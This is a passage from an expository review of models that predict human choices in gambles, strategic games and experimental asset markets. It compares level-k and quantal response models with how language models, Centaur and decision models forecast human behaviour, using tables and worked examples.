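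Nagel also ran the game with a target of half the average. The equilibrium is still 0, but level-k reasoning predicts lower numbers than before, and the first-round average was lower, at 27.1. In both versions, choices clustered around the predicted steps more than chance would explain. But only about half were near level 1 or level 2, so the model describes the group better than any one player.

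### Quantal response in 2,416 games

Quantal response takes the noise rule used for choices between gambles and applies it to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily and correctly allows for the other players' noise. Researchers can also combine noise with level-k reasoning, so that a level-1 player responds noisily to random play and a level-2 player responds noisily to level-1 play.

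*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared such models on a large scale. One of its games shows how the models' predictions differ. The first number in each cell is the player's own payoff and the second is the other person's.

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
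| Player chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The other person never does better with D, and in equilibrium the player always chooses B. But a level-1 player, who thinks C and D are equally likely, expects an average payoff of 23.5 from A and 24.5 from B. If the precision η is 0.1, this player chooses B only 52% of the time. A level-2 player with the same precision expects the other person to choose C 66% of the time, and chooses B 65% of the time. Risk aversion would make both players choose B less often, because A's payoffs vary less.

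Zhu and colleagues generated 1,208 two-player games with two options per player, or 2,416 games if each player's side is counted separately. They recruited 4,900 people online and recorded 93,460 decisions, about 39 for each of the 2,416 games. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new opponent, and got no feedback until the end, so the results describe how people play a game they have never seen before.

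Their measure of success is completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over random guessing that a model attains. They estimated what was achievable with a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs. For squared error, the formula is

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network)

Random guessing had an average squared error of 0.0875, the network 0.0073, and a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion 0.0218. The level-1 model therefore reduced error by 0.0657 relative to random guessing, which is 82% of the network's reduction of 0.0802. Zhu and colleagues average this percentage with the one from the same calculation for R², which measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the observed shares.

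| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, noise, risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, noise, separate belief about the opponent's noise, risk aversion | 86% |
| Level 1 as above, but noise varies by game | 91% |
| Level 2 as above, but both kinds of noise vary by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with levels and both kinds of noise varying by game | 97% |

Even the low score of 24% that Zhu and colleagues gave Nash equilibrium in their 2024 preprint overstates its accuracy, because they based it on R² alone. The equilibrium's squared error was 0.1625, nearly twice that of random guessing, so the formula above would give it about −94%. Equilibrium often identifies the more popular option but greatly overestimates how many people will choose it. Its typical error was 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for always forecasting 50% and 15 for the level-1 model.

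Most of the improvement comes from adding noise to the modelled choices. In the preprint, a quantal response equilibrium without risk aversion reached 76.5%, even though it assumes that people have correct beliefs about one another. Adding risk aversion raised this to 78%, and models with one, two or three levels of reasoning scored between 79% and 82%. These results strongly support modelling people's choices as imprecise, but they do little to settle how many steps people reason.

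A better model could explain little more than the neural network did in these games. With about 39 people per game, chance alone would shift the observed shares by about 6.5 percentage points, and the network's typical error was only 8.5 points.

### Harder games, noisier choices

The increase from 82% to 91% came from letting the amount of noise vary by game. A neural network used the payoffs to predict how precisely people would choose, and the quantal response formula turned that estimate into predicted choices. A forecaster can therefore use the payoffs to help estimate how many people will make mistakes, but cannot predict which people will.

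Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that affect how precisely people choose. People chose more precisely when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were less precise when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when payoffs varied more, or when the player could win much more than the opponent.

Trade-offs between the options also make a game harder. Zhu and colleagues measure the trade-off by averaging the size of the payoff gap between the two options, regardless of which is higher, and subtracting the difference between the options' average payoffs. In the game above, B pays 17 more if the other person chooses C, and A pays 15 more if the other person chooses D. The average gap is 16 and the average payoffs differ by 1, so the score is 15. The score would be 0 if one option were better whatever the other person chose.

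They combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games that scored higher, people took longer to choose and were less sure they had chosen well, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24. Their choices also responded less to differences in expected payoff. The correlations are modest, and the index explains only about a third of the variation in estimated precision. Still, it gives a forecaster a reason, before seeing anyone play, to trust the rational model more in simple games than in complex ones.

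### New stakes and new participants

A model that fits one set of choices can fail on another even if people's psychology has not changed. For example, suppose we keep the value of η fitted to the $5 choice but multiply all the amounts by ten, so that people choose between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $120. The difference in value grows more than sevenfold, so the formula predicts that 99% of people will take the sure money. Nothing in the original choice supports such a confident forecast. Some researchers avoid this problem by rescaling the payoffs in every game to the same average and spread before fitting a model.

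How well a model predicts also depends on the participants. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that models trained on the online dataset choices13k predicted laboratory choices poorly, and vice versa. A network trained on laboratory data typically missed by 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and by 17 on the online ones. Online participants chose closer to 50–50 even when one gamble was clearly better. When Thomas and colleagues assumed that some online participants were guessing and the rest chose more noisily than people in the laboratory, the error fell from 17 to 12 points, which accounted for more than half of the gap between the two datasets.

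A forecaster predicting how people will choose a mortgage should therefore not assume they will be as careless as online volunteers playing for small sums. More data of the same kind cannot correct this mistake, since choices13k was by far the larger dataset.

Models transfer better between similar settings. Zhu and colleagues fitted their models to the original games and applied them unchanged to the 500 new ones, where the models' ranking was much the same. Behavioural theory may also help when the setting changes. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that a hybrid of BEAST and machine learning predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, and predicted choices in unfamiliar experimental contexts better than direct extrapolation from earlier results. However, participants in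 these experiments were told every payoff exactly and, in most of the gambles, every probability. Zhu and colleagues warn that in real life, outcomes and other people's intentions are often ambiguous.

### What experience changes

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. In the two-thirds game, the median choice started between 28 and 35, depending on the session, and ended between 3 and 10. In one session the average had fallen to 3.2 by the fourth round, which made the target 2.1. The equilibrium choice of 0 missed that target by 2.1, while the original level-2 choice of 22.2 missed it by about 20. In that round, a forecaster who still applied people's first-round bias would have done much worse than one who assumed equilibrium.

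Players kept reasoning to about the same depth, though. Nagel measured each choice against the previous round's average and found that two steps remained the most common depth. In the same session, the averages in the first three rounds were 37.7, 20.2 and 10.0. Two steps from each gives 16.8, 9.0 and 4.4, and the median choices that followed were 17, 9 and 3. The rule was less accurate in another session, where it gives 17.6 for the second round and the median was 29. Still, it shows how a stable habit can produce behaviour that looks more and more rational.

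How quickly people reach equilibrium depends on the game. Nagel also tried a target of four-thirds of the average, which makes it an equilibrium for everyone to choose 100. From the second round on, 100 was the best reply to the other players' choices, and the share of players choosing it rose from 16% in the second round to 68% in the fourth. In the two-thirds game, 0 was never the best reply, and only one player ever chose a number below 1.

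Experienced people may also depart from the textbook strategy on purpose. Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied players who knew how to guarantee a win in a turn-based game. When they learned that their opponent was inexperienced, they were more likely to give up the sure win and try for a higher payoff. To predict their choices, a forecaster needs to know both their skill and their beliefs about the opponent.

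### Averages and individuals

Most of these models predict the share of a group that will choose each option. That is enough to plan a vaccination campaign, but it may be useless against a single opponent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the population shows heads half the time, a forecast of 50% is accurate as an average but doesn't help anyone win. Yet a player who alternates between heads and tails is easy to beat once their opponent notices the pattern.

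Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, predicted individual moves in 12 games that people had played for 200 rounds each. They trained networks on 11 of the games and tested them on the twelfth, using only the two players' last 20 moves. The networks outperformed equilibrium models, standard models of learning and the best possible fixed forecast. Their best networks predicted about 79% of moves correctly.

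Kolumbus and Noti also calculated what a player would earn by best responding to each forecast, as a percentage of the most that player could have earned in hindsight. The networks did best on this measure too, at around 87%. But the calculation used recorded moves, so the opponents could not notice the exploitation and change their play.

Knowing something about the individual also helps predict choices between gambles. Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to each participant and predicted that person's other decisions with an average squared error of 0.058, slightly lower than the 0.063 for prospect theory, a simpler model. Both errors are several times larger than those for predicting the share of a group that chooses each gamble, partly because one person's choices vary more than a group's average.

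### Taking the rational part out

Prospect theory, BEAST and quantal response all keep some form of the rational calculation. They weight each payoff by how likely people think it is, and they predict that people choose better options more often. A model might in principle predict just as well without this calculation, by learning simple rules such as "pick the row with the biggest number".

D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, tested this idea for games. An earlier neural network, GameNet, had predicted human play well by learning its own version of level-0 behaviour and adding levels of reasoning on top. D'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's supposedly simple level 0 could already predict an opponent's choice and respond to it. Their replacement, ElementaryNet, provably cannot do this, because it first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single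 number, such as their sum or difference, and so discards information needed for such a response. It can still learn complicated rules of thumb, such as seeking the largest payoff, avoiding the worst one or choosing the fairest outcome.

The comparison covered 26,553 decisions in 366 games from 12 earlier studies. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a noisy cognitive hierarchy model with only two adjustable parameters. With one added level of players who respond noisily to its predictions, it did about as well as GameNet. People in these games evidently thought about what others would do, and no rule of thumb the network could learn made up for omitting that reasoning.

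Adding a second or third level made ElementaryNet's predictions considerably worse. D'Eon and colleagues suspect the extra flexibility let the model fit noise in the training data. A forecaster with a few hundred games to learn from may therefore do best by assuming people respond sensibly but imprecisely to a simple guess about what everyone else will do.

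## What language models assume about people

Unlike prospect theory and level-k reasoning, a language model has no explicit formula for how people choose, so researchers infer its assumptions about people from its answers. They ask it to predict what people will choose, to interpret a choice someone has made, or to choose for itself. The model's own choices are the weakest evidence, because a model that chooses rationally may still predict that other people will make mistakes.

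### Forecasts that follow expected value

Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on the 9,831 choices between gambles described earlier. In the main task, a model predicted which gamble a participant would pick. Some prompts asked for an immediate answer, while others told the model to reason step by step first. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices of an expected-value maximizer, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Larger models' predictions tended to be closer to the maximizer's choices. The correlation was 0.57 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 0.80 with 70 billion.

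Reasoning improved the predictions in one respect and often worsened them in another.

| Model | Correlation with people, immediate answer | Squared error | Correlation with people, after reasoning | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.128 | 0.46 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.114 | 0.61 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.137 | 0.63 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.199 | 0.62 | 0.164 |

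After reasoning, all four models better predicted which gambles people would find more attractive, but three of them made larger errors. In a trial run on 1,000 decisions, a model that reasoned gave the same answer each time it saw the same problem, so Liu and colleagues collected one answer per problem. Each forecast was therefore 0% or 100%, like the forecast that nobody will take the sure $5. Asking the models what share of participants would choose each gamble gave similar results.

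Immediate answers were not reliably more humanlike. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers fit a mixture of using the stated probabilities correctly and ignoring them. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices. It predicted that monkeys would be less rational than people, and those predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

The models clearly left out something that affects people's choices, though some of it may have been caution instead of error.

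### How people read one another

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. Someone who takes a red candy when they could have had a blue one and a green one together probably likes red a lot, but taking a red candy when nothing else is on offer reveals very little. In a 2017 experiment, people ranked 47 such decisions by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy.

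A rational observer would assume that people usually choose what they value most, then infer their values from their choices using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with this method. So people interpret others' choices as rational, even though their own choices often depart from the rational model.

GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. In another version, the items were electric shocks instead of candies, and people's rankings differed more from the rational method's. GPT-4o's rankings then correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the rational ones (0.74 at most). This suggests that the model had learned how people expect one another to behave, which is different from how they actually behave.

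Liu and colleagues suggest two possible causes of this, but tested neither. One is that writers and editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from. The other is that people who rate a model's answers during training may reward those that match how they expect a person to behave. If so, people are poor judges of whether a simulated person is realistic, because they have the same mistaken expectations that shaped the model.

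Later models also tend to behave like rational actors when they choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned before answering, and that they maximized expected gains unless told otherwise. According to the fits in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, GPT-5.1, Gemini Pro and DeepSeek-R1 almost always chose the gamble they valued more, while people's choices were much noisier. However, a model that chooses this way may not expect people to do the same.

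### Two games, different errors

In games, a model's choice is better evidence of what it expects, because the best choice depends on what the other players do. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the guessing game, in which the player whose guess is closest to a fraction of the group's average wins. Each model answered every version 50 times. The prompt described the other players and told the model it had the same skills and knowledge as them.

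The models chose lower numbers than people in both versions taken from Nagel's experiment. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume more sophisticated competitors than human players do. But a low number can still be right, because the winning number is always below the average. Dividing a model's choice by the target fraction gives the group average that would make that choice right, ignoring the small effect of the model's own number. The table compares this implied average with the real one.

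| Player | Choice, target ½ | Implied average | Choice, target ⅔ | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41 | 22.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25 | 16.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 18 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| People (actual average) | 27.1 | 27 | 36.7 | 37 |

If the models were trying to win, only Llama 4 Maverick treated people as close to perfectly rational. GPT-4o expected people to reason less than they did when the target was half the average, and slightly more when it was two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly right in one game but far off in the other.

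All five models chose lower numbers against experts than against students, as people do. In an 18-player game, economics students averaged 29.3 and audiences at game theory conferences averaged 19.0. GPT-4o's number fell from 26.1 against students to 20.5 against experts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell much further than people's did, from 23.3 to 7.4. Choices also varied with model size. In Nagel's two-thirds game, an older Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 53, and one with 405 billion averaged 17.7.

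When only two people play the two-thirds game, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. None of the models' explanations included this point, so the low numbers did not come from a full analysis of the game. The prompts also didn't mention a prize, unlike the original experiments.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in a less familiar game. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. The typical person asks for 17, which is level 3. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models in early 2024, and all the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20.

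That is not equilibrium play either, because a player in equilibrium asks for 19 or 20 only 15% of the time. Asking for 20 guarantees 20, so in equilibrium every other amount a player might request must also pay 20 on average. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

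Gao and colleagues suspect that memorization explains the contrast. The models could recite the instructions for classic games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not for the money-request game. A model's low number in the guessing game may therefore partly reflect what people have written about that game. But the two experiments used different models, so the game may not be the only reason the results differ.

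### Before and after post-training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further on instructions and human ratings to produce a post-trained model. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They call the post-trained models "aligned".

The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game that last several rounds:

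- **Bargaining:** two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer.
- **Persuasion:** over 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and the person decides whether to buy.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller exchange prices, and the person can accept, reject or deal with someone else.
- **Repeated matrix games:** the person plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

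The prompt contained the rules and the history of the game so far. Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave each possible next word, such as "accept" or "reject", and scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. They compared models in pairs, and excluded a pair from a type of game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers or both had correlations below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons in the multi-round games.

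| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |

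The format of the prompt does not explain the base models' advantage. They still won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and when both received the chat format designed for post-trained models. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not eliminate this advantage either. With that wording, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

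The difference appears from the second round on, when base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. By then, the players have a history and may be rewarding fair treatment or retaliating for unfair treatment. They can't do this in the one-shot games, which came from Zhu and colleagues' collection, and equilibrium predicts people's choices in those games moderately well. Post-trained models' predictions also correlated more with equilibrium there (0.41 on average) than base models' predictions did (0.28).

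Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a related weakness when models play a game themselves. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it earns the group 1.6 but costs the contributor a net 0.6. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the rounds pass. Qwen 2.5 models of every size tested kept their contributions level or raised them, even when told it was the last round. An equilibrium player would contribute nothing from the start, so the models weren't too rational, but they didn't behave like people either.

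### How ratings could distort a forecast

Shapira and colleagues' explanation uses a standard result about training on ratings. If training balances a high reward against staying close to the base model, the best possible outcome is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability the base model gives to answer x, r(x) is the reward for that answer, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

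For example, suppose one player has just cheated the other, and the base model correctly gives a 60% chance that the victim retaliates and a 40% chance that they cooperate. If cooperation earns a reward of 1, retaliation earns 0 and β is 0.5, the weight on cooperation becomes 0.4 × e², or 2.96, while the weight on retaliation stays at 0.6. The new model therefore gives cooperation 83% and retaliation 17%. It still has the information that people retaliate, but training has reduced how much that information affects its output.

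This could well be part of the explanation, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure any rewards or test the mechanism directly. People who rate a model's replies could give a high rating to an accurate forecast of retaliation if they had asked for a forecast. The explanation therefore works only if learning to give cooperative replies also changes what the model predicts about others.

This explanation also treats two standards of good behaviour as one. Raters are said to prefer cooperation and fairness, but the equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Post-trained models also did better in one-shot dilemmas, by 57 to 14, which a preference for cooperation does not obviously explain. Another possible reason, according to Shapira and colleagues, is that textbooks and other training text discuss one-shot games at length, and post-training may reinforce the textbook answers.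 A general loss of ability is a less likely cause, because it would have made post-trained models worse everywhere.

The experiment has other limits. The people in the multi-round games were playing against language models, though they hadn't been told so for certain. They chose between two or three options, so the results may not extend to decisions such as how much to offer. The experiment used only models that anyone can download, because developers of closed models do not release the base versions.

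*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) supports the main result with a much larger set of psychological experiments. Across model families, sizes and training methods, post-training made models worse at matching human behaviour. Newer base models matched it better than older ones, but post-training also worsened them more. Training that makes models more useful as assistants may therefore make them worse as models of people.

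### Better on lotteries, still too rational

Post-trained models predict people's choices between lotteries better than base models do, while Liu and colleagues found that models overstate how rational people are in such choices. Both results can be true because the first is based on correlation, which measures whether forecasts rise and fall with people's choices, not whether they are at the right level. For example, a forecaster could correctly rank three problems by how many people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, yet overestimate that number in all three.

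| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Correlation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 65% | 75% | | |
| Post-trained model | 80% | 90% | 100% | 1 | 0.063 |
| Base model | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.009 |

In this invented example, the post-trained model has the higher correlation even though it greatly overstates how rational people are. The base model has a much smaller error but does not predict which problems people find easier. The two experiments also obtained predictions in different ways. Liu and colleagues found the strongest lean towards expected value after step-by-step reasoning, while Shapira and colleagues used the probability of the next word, without reasoning.

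A forecaster with a few records of real choices would do better with the post-trained model, because they could learn to subtract 25 points from its forecasts and get all three right. No such adjustment would help the base model, but a forecaster with no records would do better with it.

### Training on human choices

Training a model on records of behaviour, rather than on ratings of what people approve of, might teach it what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur this way. They compiled written descriptions of 160 psychological experiments, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, into a dataset called Psych-101. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices but not the surrounding instructions.

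They held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with psychological models designed for each task. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside the collection. The table converts the log scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialized model |
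|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In four economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's responses with only 35%, which suggests it had learned something specific to people.

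### What Centaur uses to predict

Critics soon asked whether Centaur was responding to the tasks at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of its advantage came from patterns in each person's sequence of choices. Centaur could beat specialized models on some tasks even when the prompt didn't contain the task, and it did worse than them on other tasks when the prompt left out the person's earlier choices.

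Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or replaced the instructions in four tasks. One replacement told the model always to answer J. Following this instruction would have made its predictions of people's choices very bad, but Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it was making some use of the rest of the text.

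A person's past choices are legitimate evidence of what they will do next. But if a forecaster wants to know how people will respond to something new, such as a change in rules or prices, a model that mostly continues past patterns would miss the effect of the change.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test of the shortcut criticism. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. Their measure is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives:

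R = (ln k − loss with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. Guessing among k options gives a loss of ln k, which is 0.69 for two options. If the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.48 when the instructions are missing, R is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44) = 0.21/0.25, or 84%.

| What the prompt contained | Advantage that survived |
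|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Format and past choices, with details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" | −12% |
| Past choices and the list of options | −26% |

The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough in most experiments, although they were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined. Oh and Gobet also confirm that models perform almost as well without the instructions. The results are good evidence that this kind of training does not just teach a model to continue a pattern, though Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models rather than Centaur.

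All 14 of their models predicted familiar experiments better than the best model not trained on human choices, but only three did so on 18 experiments outside the collection. Larger models did better on these new experiments, though size made little difference on familiar ones. Training on human choices is therefore most dependable when the forecaster already has records of people facing the same kind of decision.

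### Predicting the next choice or the whole sequence

A model can predict each next choice well and still fail to behave like a person over a longer period. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and switches once, when the other machine becomes the better one. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only at the switch, but if it generates the whole sequence, it never switches.

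In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur choose repeatedly between two machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the machine that used to pay out more often. The original Llama adapted more clearly, even though it was worse at predicting individual choices. The comparison data for this task came from a standard model of learning, not from people.

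Namazova and colleagues used human data from a task in which people chose between slot machines and had either one or six choices left. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have enough choices left to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people did and earned similar rewards. This disagreement is unresolved. Centaur also failed to match people in Gao and colleagues' money-request game. A model's accuracy at predicting one reply at a time is therefore not enough reason for a forecaster to trust its simulation of a long negotiation.

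Other critics object to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it models behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds that its outputs resemble people's but that it departs from the constraints on human learning. Those objections matter less for forecasting, because a model can predict a choice without explaining it. But *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment, because it lacks basic human limits. If so, its forecasts may fail when conditions change.

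### Too little variety

More recent models often identify the most common human answer but understate how much people differ. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with human data from a spending survey, economic games and a hiring experiment.

The survey asked American households what they would do if their future earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%, with seven possible answers to each question. Each model answered as 1,000 different people, using details such as age, income and education. Saxena and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving all seven answers equal shares, which requires no knowledge of households, scored 0.66. Most of the language models did worse, scoring between 1.22 and 2.47,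 but two models, Gemini Argon and GLM Flash, beat equal shares.

In the hiring experiment, real applicants for call-centre work chose between an ordinary office job and a more flexible one, such as one with the option to work from home, at different rates of pay. As the pay gap changed, the share of applicants who preferred the flexible job changed gradually, whereas the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. Inattention does not explain the gradual change, because the analysis had already corrected for the estimated share of applicants who chose at random.

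One would expect an abrupt switch from a group of identical people who never make mistakes. Real applicants may all choose sensibly but value working from home differently. A model can therefore go wrong by assuming that people are either more similar or more rational than they are. An employer who relied on these forecasts would expect a small change in pay to have either no effect or a very large one.

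Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, a newer kind of system that takes a written question and returns a probability for each option. In all three settings, the four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did. In the economic games, however, language models were better at giving the most typical answers. Asking directly for probabilities seems to help match the range of human answers, but it does not guarantee better predictions of what people usually do.

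The hiring experiment is closer to everyday life than a choice between gambles, but it is still weak evidence about votes or policy decisions. Shapira and colleagues warn that simulated voters may behave like idealized ones, though they did not test any. Forecasting contests score AI systems on real events, but an average score does not show whether the systems err by assuming people are more rational than they are. Researchers could test this by picking questions on which a rational actor and a typical one would decide differently, then checking the direction of the forecast errors.

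## Markets, where prices depend on what others expect

Unlike a household deciding how much to spend, which can usually ignore what other households will do, an investor often has to consider other people's behavior, because next year's share price depends on what they will then pay. A forecaster can therefore try to predict either a share's fundamental value or the price it will sell for. The fundamental value is the present value of the share's expected payments, and depends on things like profits and interest rates. The price also depends on other investors and their mistakes.

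In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose choices come closest to the average wins. To win, a reader has to set their own taste aside and guess what the others will choose, while the others do the same. The two-thirds guessing game works in much the same way.

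A share can pay dividends, so an investor who plans never to sell it can compare those payments with the price and ignore what other investors expect. Prices therefore have some connection to value, but how close it is depends on whether people gain by trading when the two differ.

### A market made of forecasts

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments*, built a laboratory market simple enough to work through by hand. Six people play advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. They do not trade. A computer turns their forecasts into a price:

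price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend per period, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60, because 60 in the bank would also earn 3 a period. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60 again. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

Subtracting 60 from both sides shows what happens to a mistake:

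price − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

About 95% of any shared error ends up in the price. If all six people forecast 100, the price is 98.1 and each of them misses by 1.9. A forecast earns 1,300 points minus 26.5 times the squared error, or nothing if the error is above 7. Each person would therefore earn about 1,204 points, even though together they had overpriced the asset by almost two-thirds.

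Now suppose five people always forecast 100, while the sixth works out that the asset is worth 60 and forecasts that. The price is 91.7, so the sixth person misses by 31.7 and earns nothing. To do better, they must allow for the other forecasts and for the effect of their own. If x is their forecast, it is exactly right when

x = ((5 × 100 + x)/6 + 3) / 1.05

which gives x = 97.7.

| Sixth person's forecast | Price | Sixth person's points | Points for each of the others |
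|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 91.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 97.7 | 97.7 | 1,300 | 1,164 |

The perfect forecast pushes the price 6 points further from fundamental value and close enough to 100 to reward the other five for their mistake. The sixth person could not correct the price alone, because even a forecast of 0 would leave it at 82.2. A forecaster should give 60 to someone who wants to know what the asset is worth and 97.7 to someone who plans to sell it next period.

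Real participants strayed much further from 60. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) compared the human results with those of language models and defined a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human markets had a bubble, and the average peak was about 13 times fundamental value.

The gap between price and value grows only if people forecast a gap more than 5% larger than the last one, as they may when they expect a rising trend to continue. Steady optimism cannot make it grow, because if everyone simply forecasts the last price they saw, the gap shrinks by about 5% each period.

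Rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are right on average given how the market works, does not fix the price at 60 either. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by exactly 5% a period, it does, and every forecast is correct. But in 80% of the human bubbles, the gap grew significantly faster than that. A forecaster who assumed rational expectations would have had several possible price paths, none of which matched what people did.

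### Limits to arbitrage

Real investors can bet against a price they think is wrong by buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive. This trading, which economists loosely call arbitrage, tends to push prices back towards value. It is the main reason to expect rational prices from a market in which many people are irrational.

A mispricing can get worse before it corrects. Suppose a share is worth $60 and sells for $100. A trader borrows one, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for $60 and keep the difference. If the price first rises to $150, the trader has lost $50 on paper, and the lender may demand more security. A trader with only $50 of their own would then have to buy the share back at $150, losing the whole $50, even if the price later falls to $60. The forced purchase also pushes the price up a little more.

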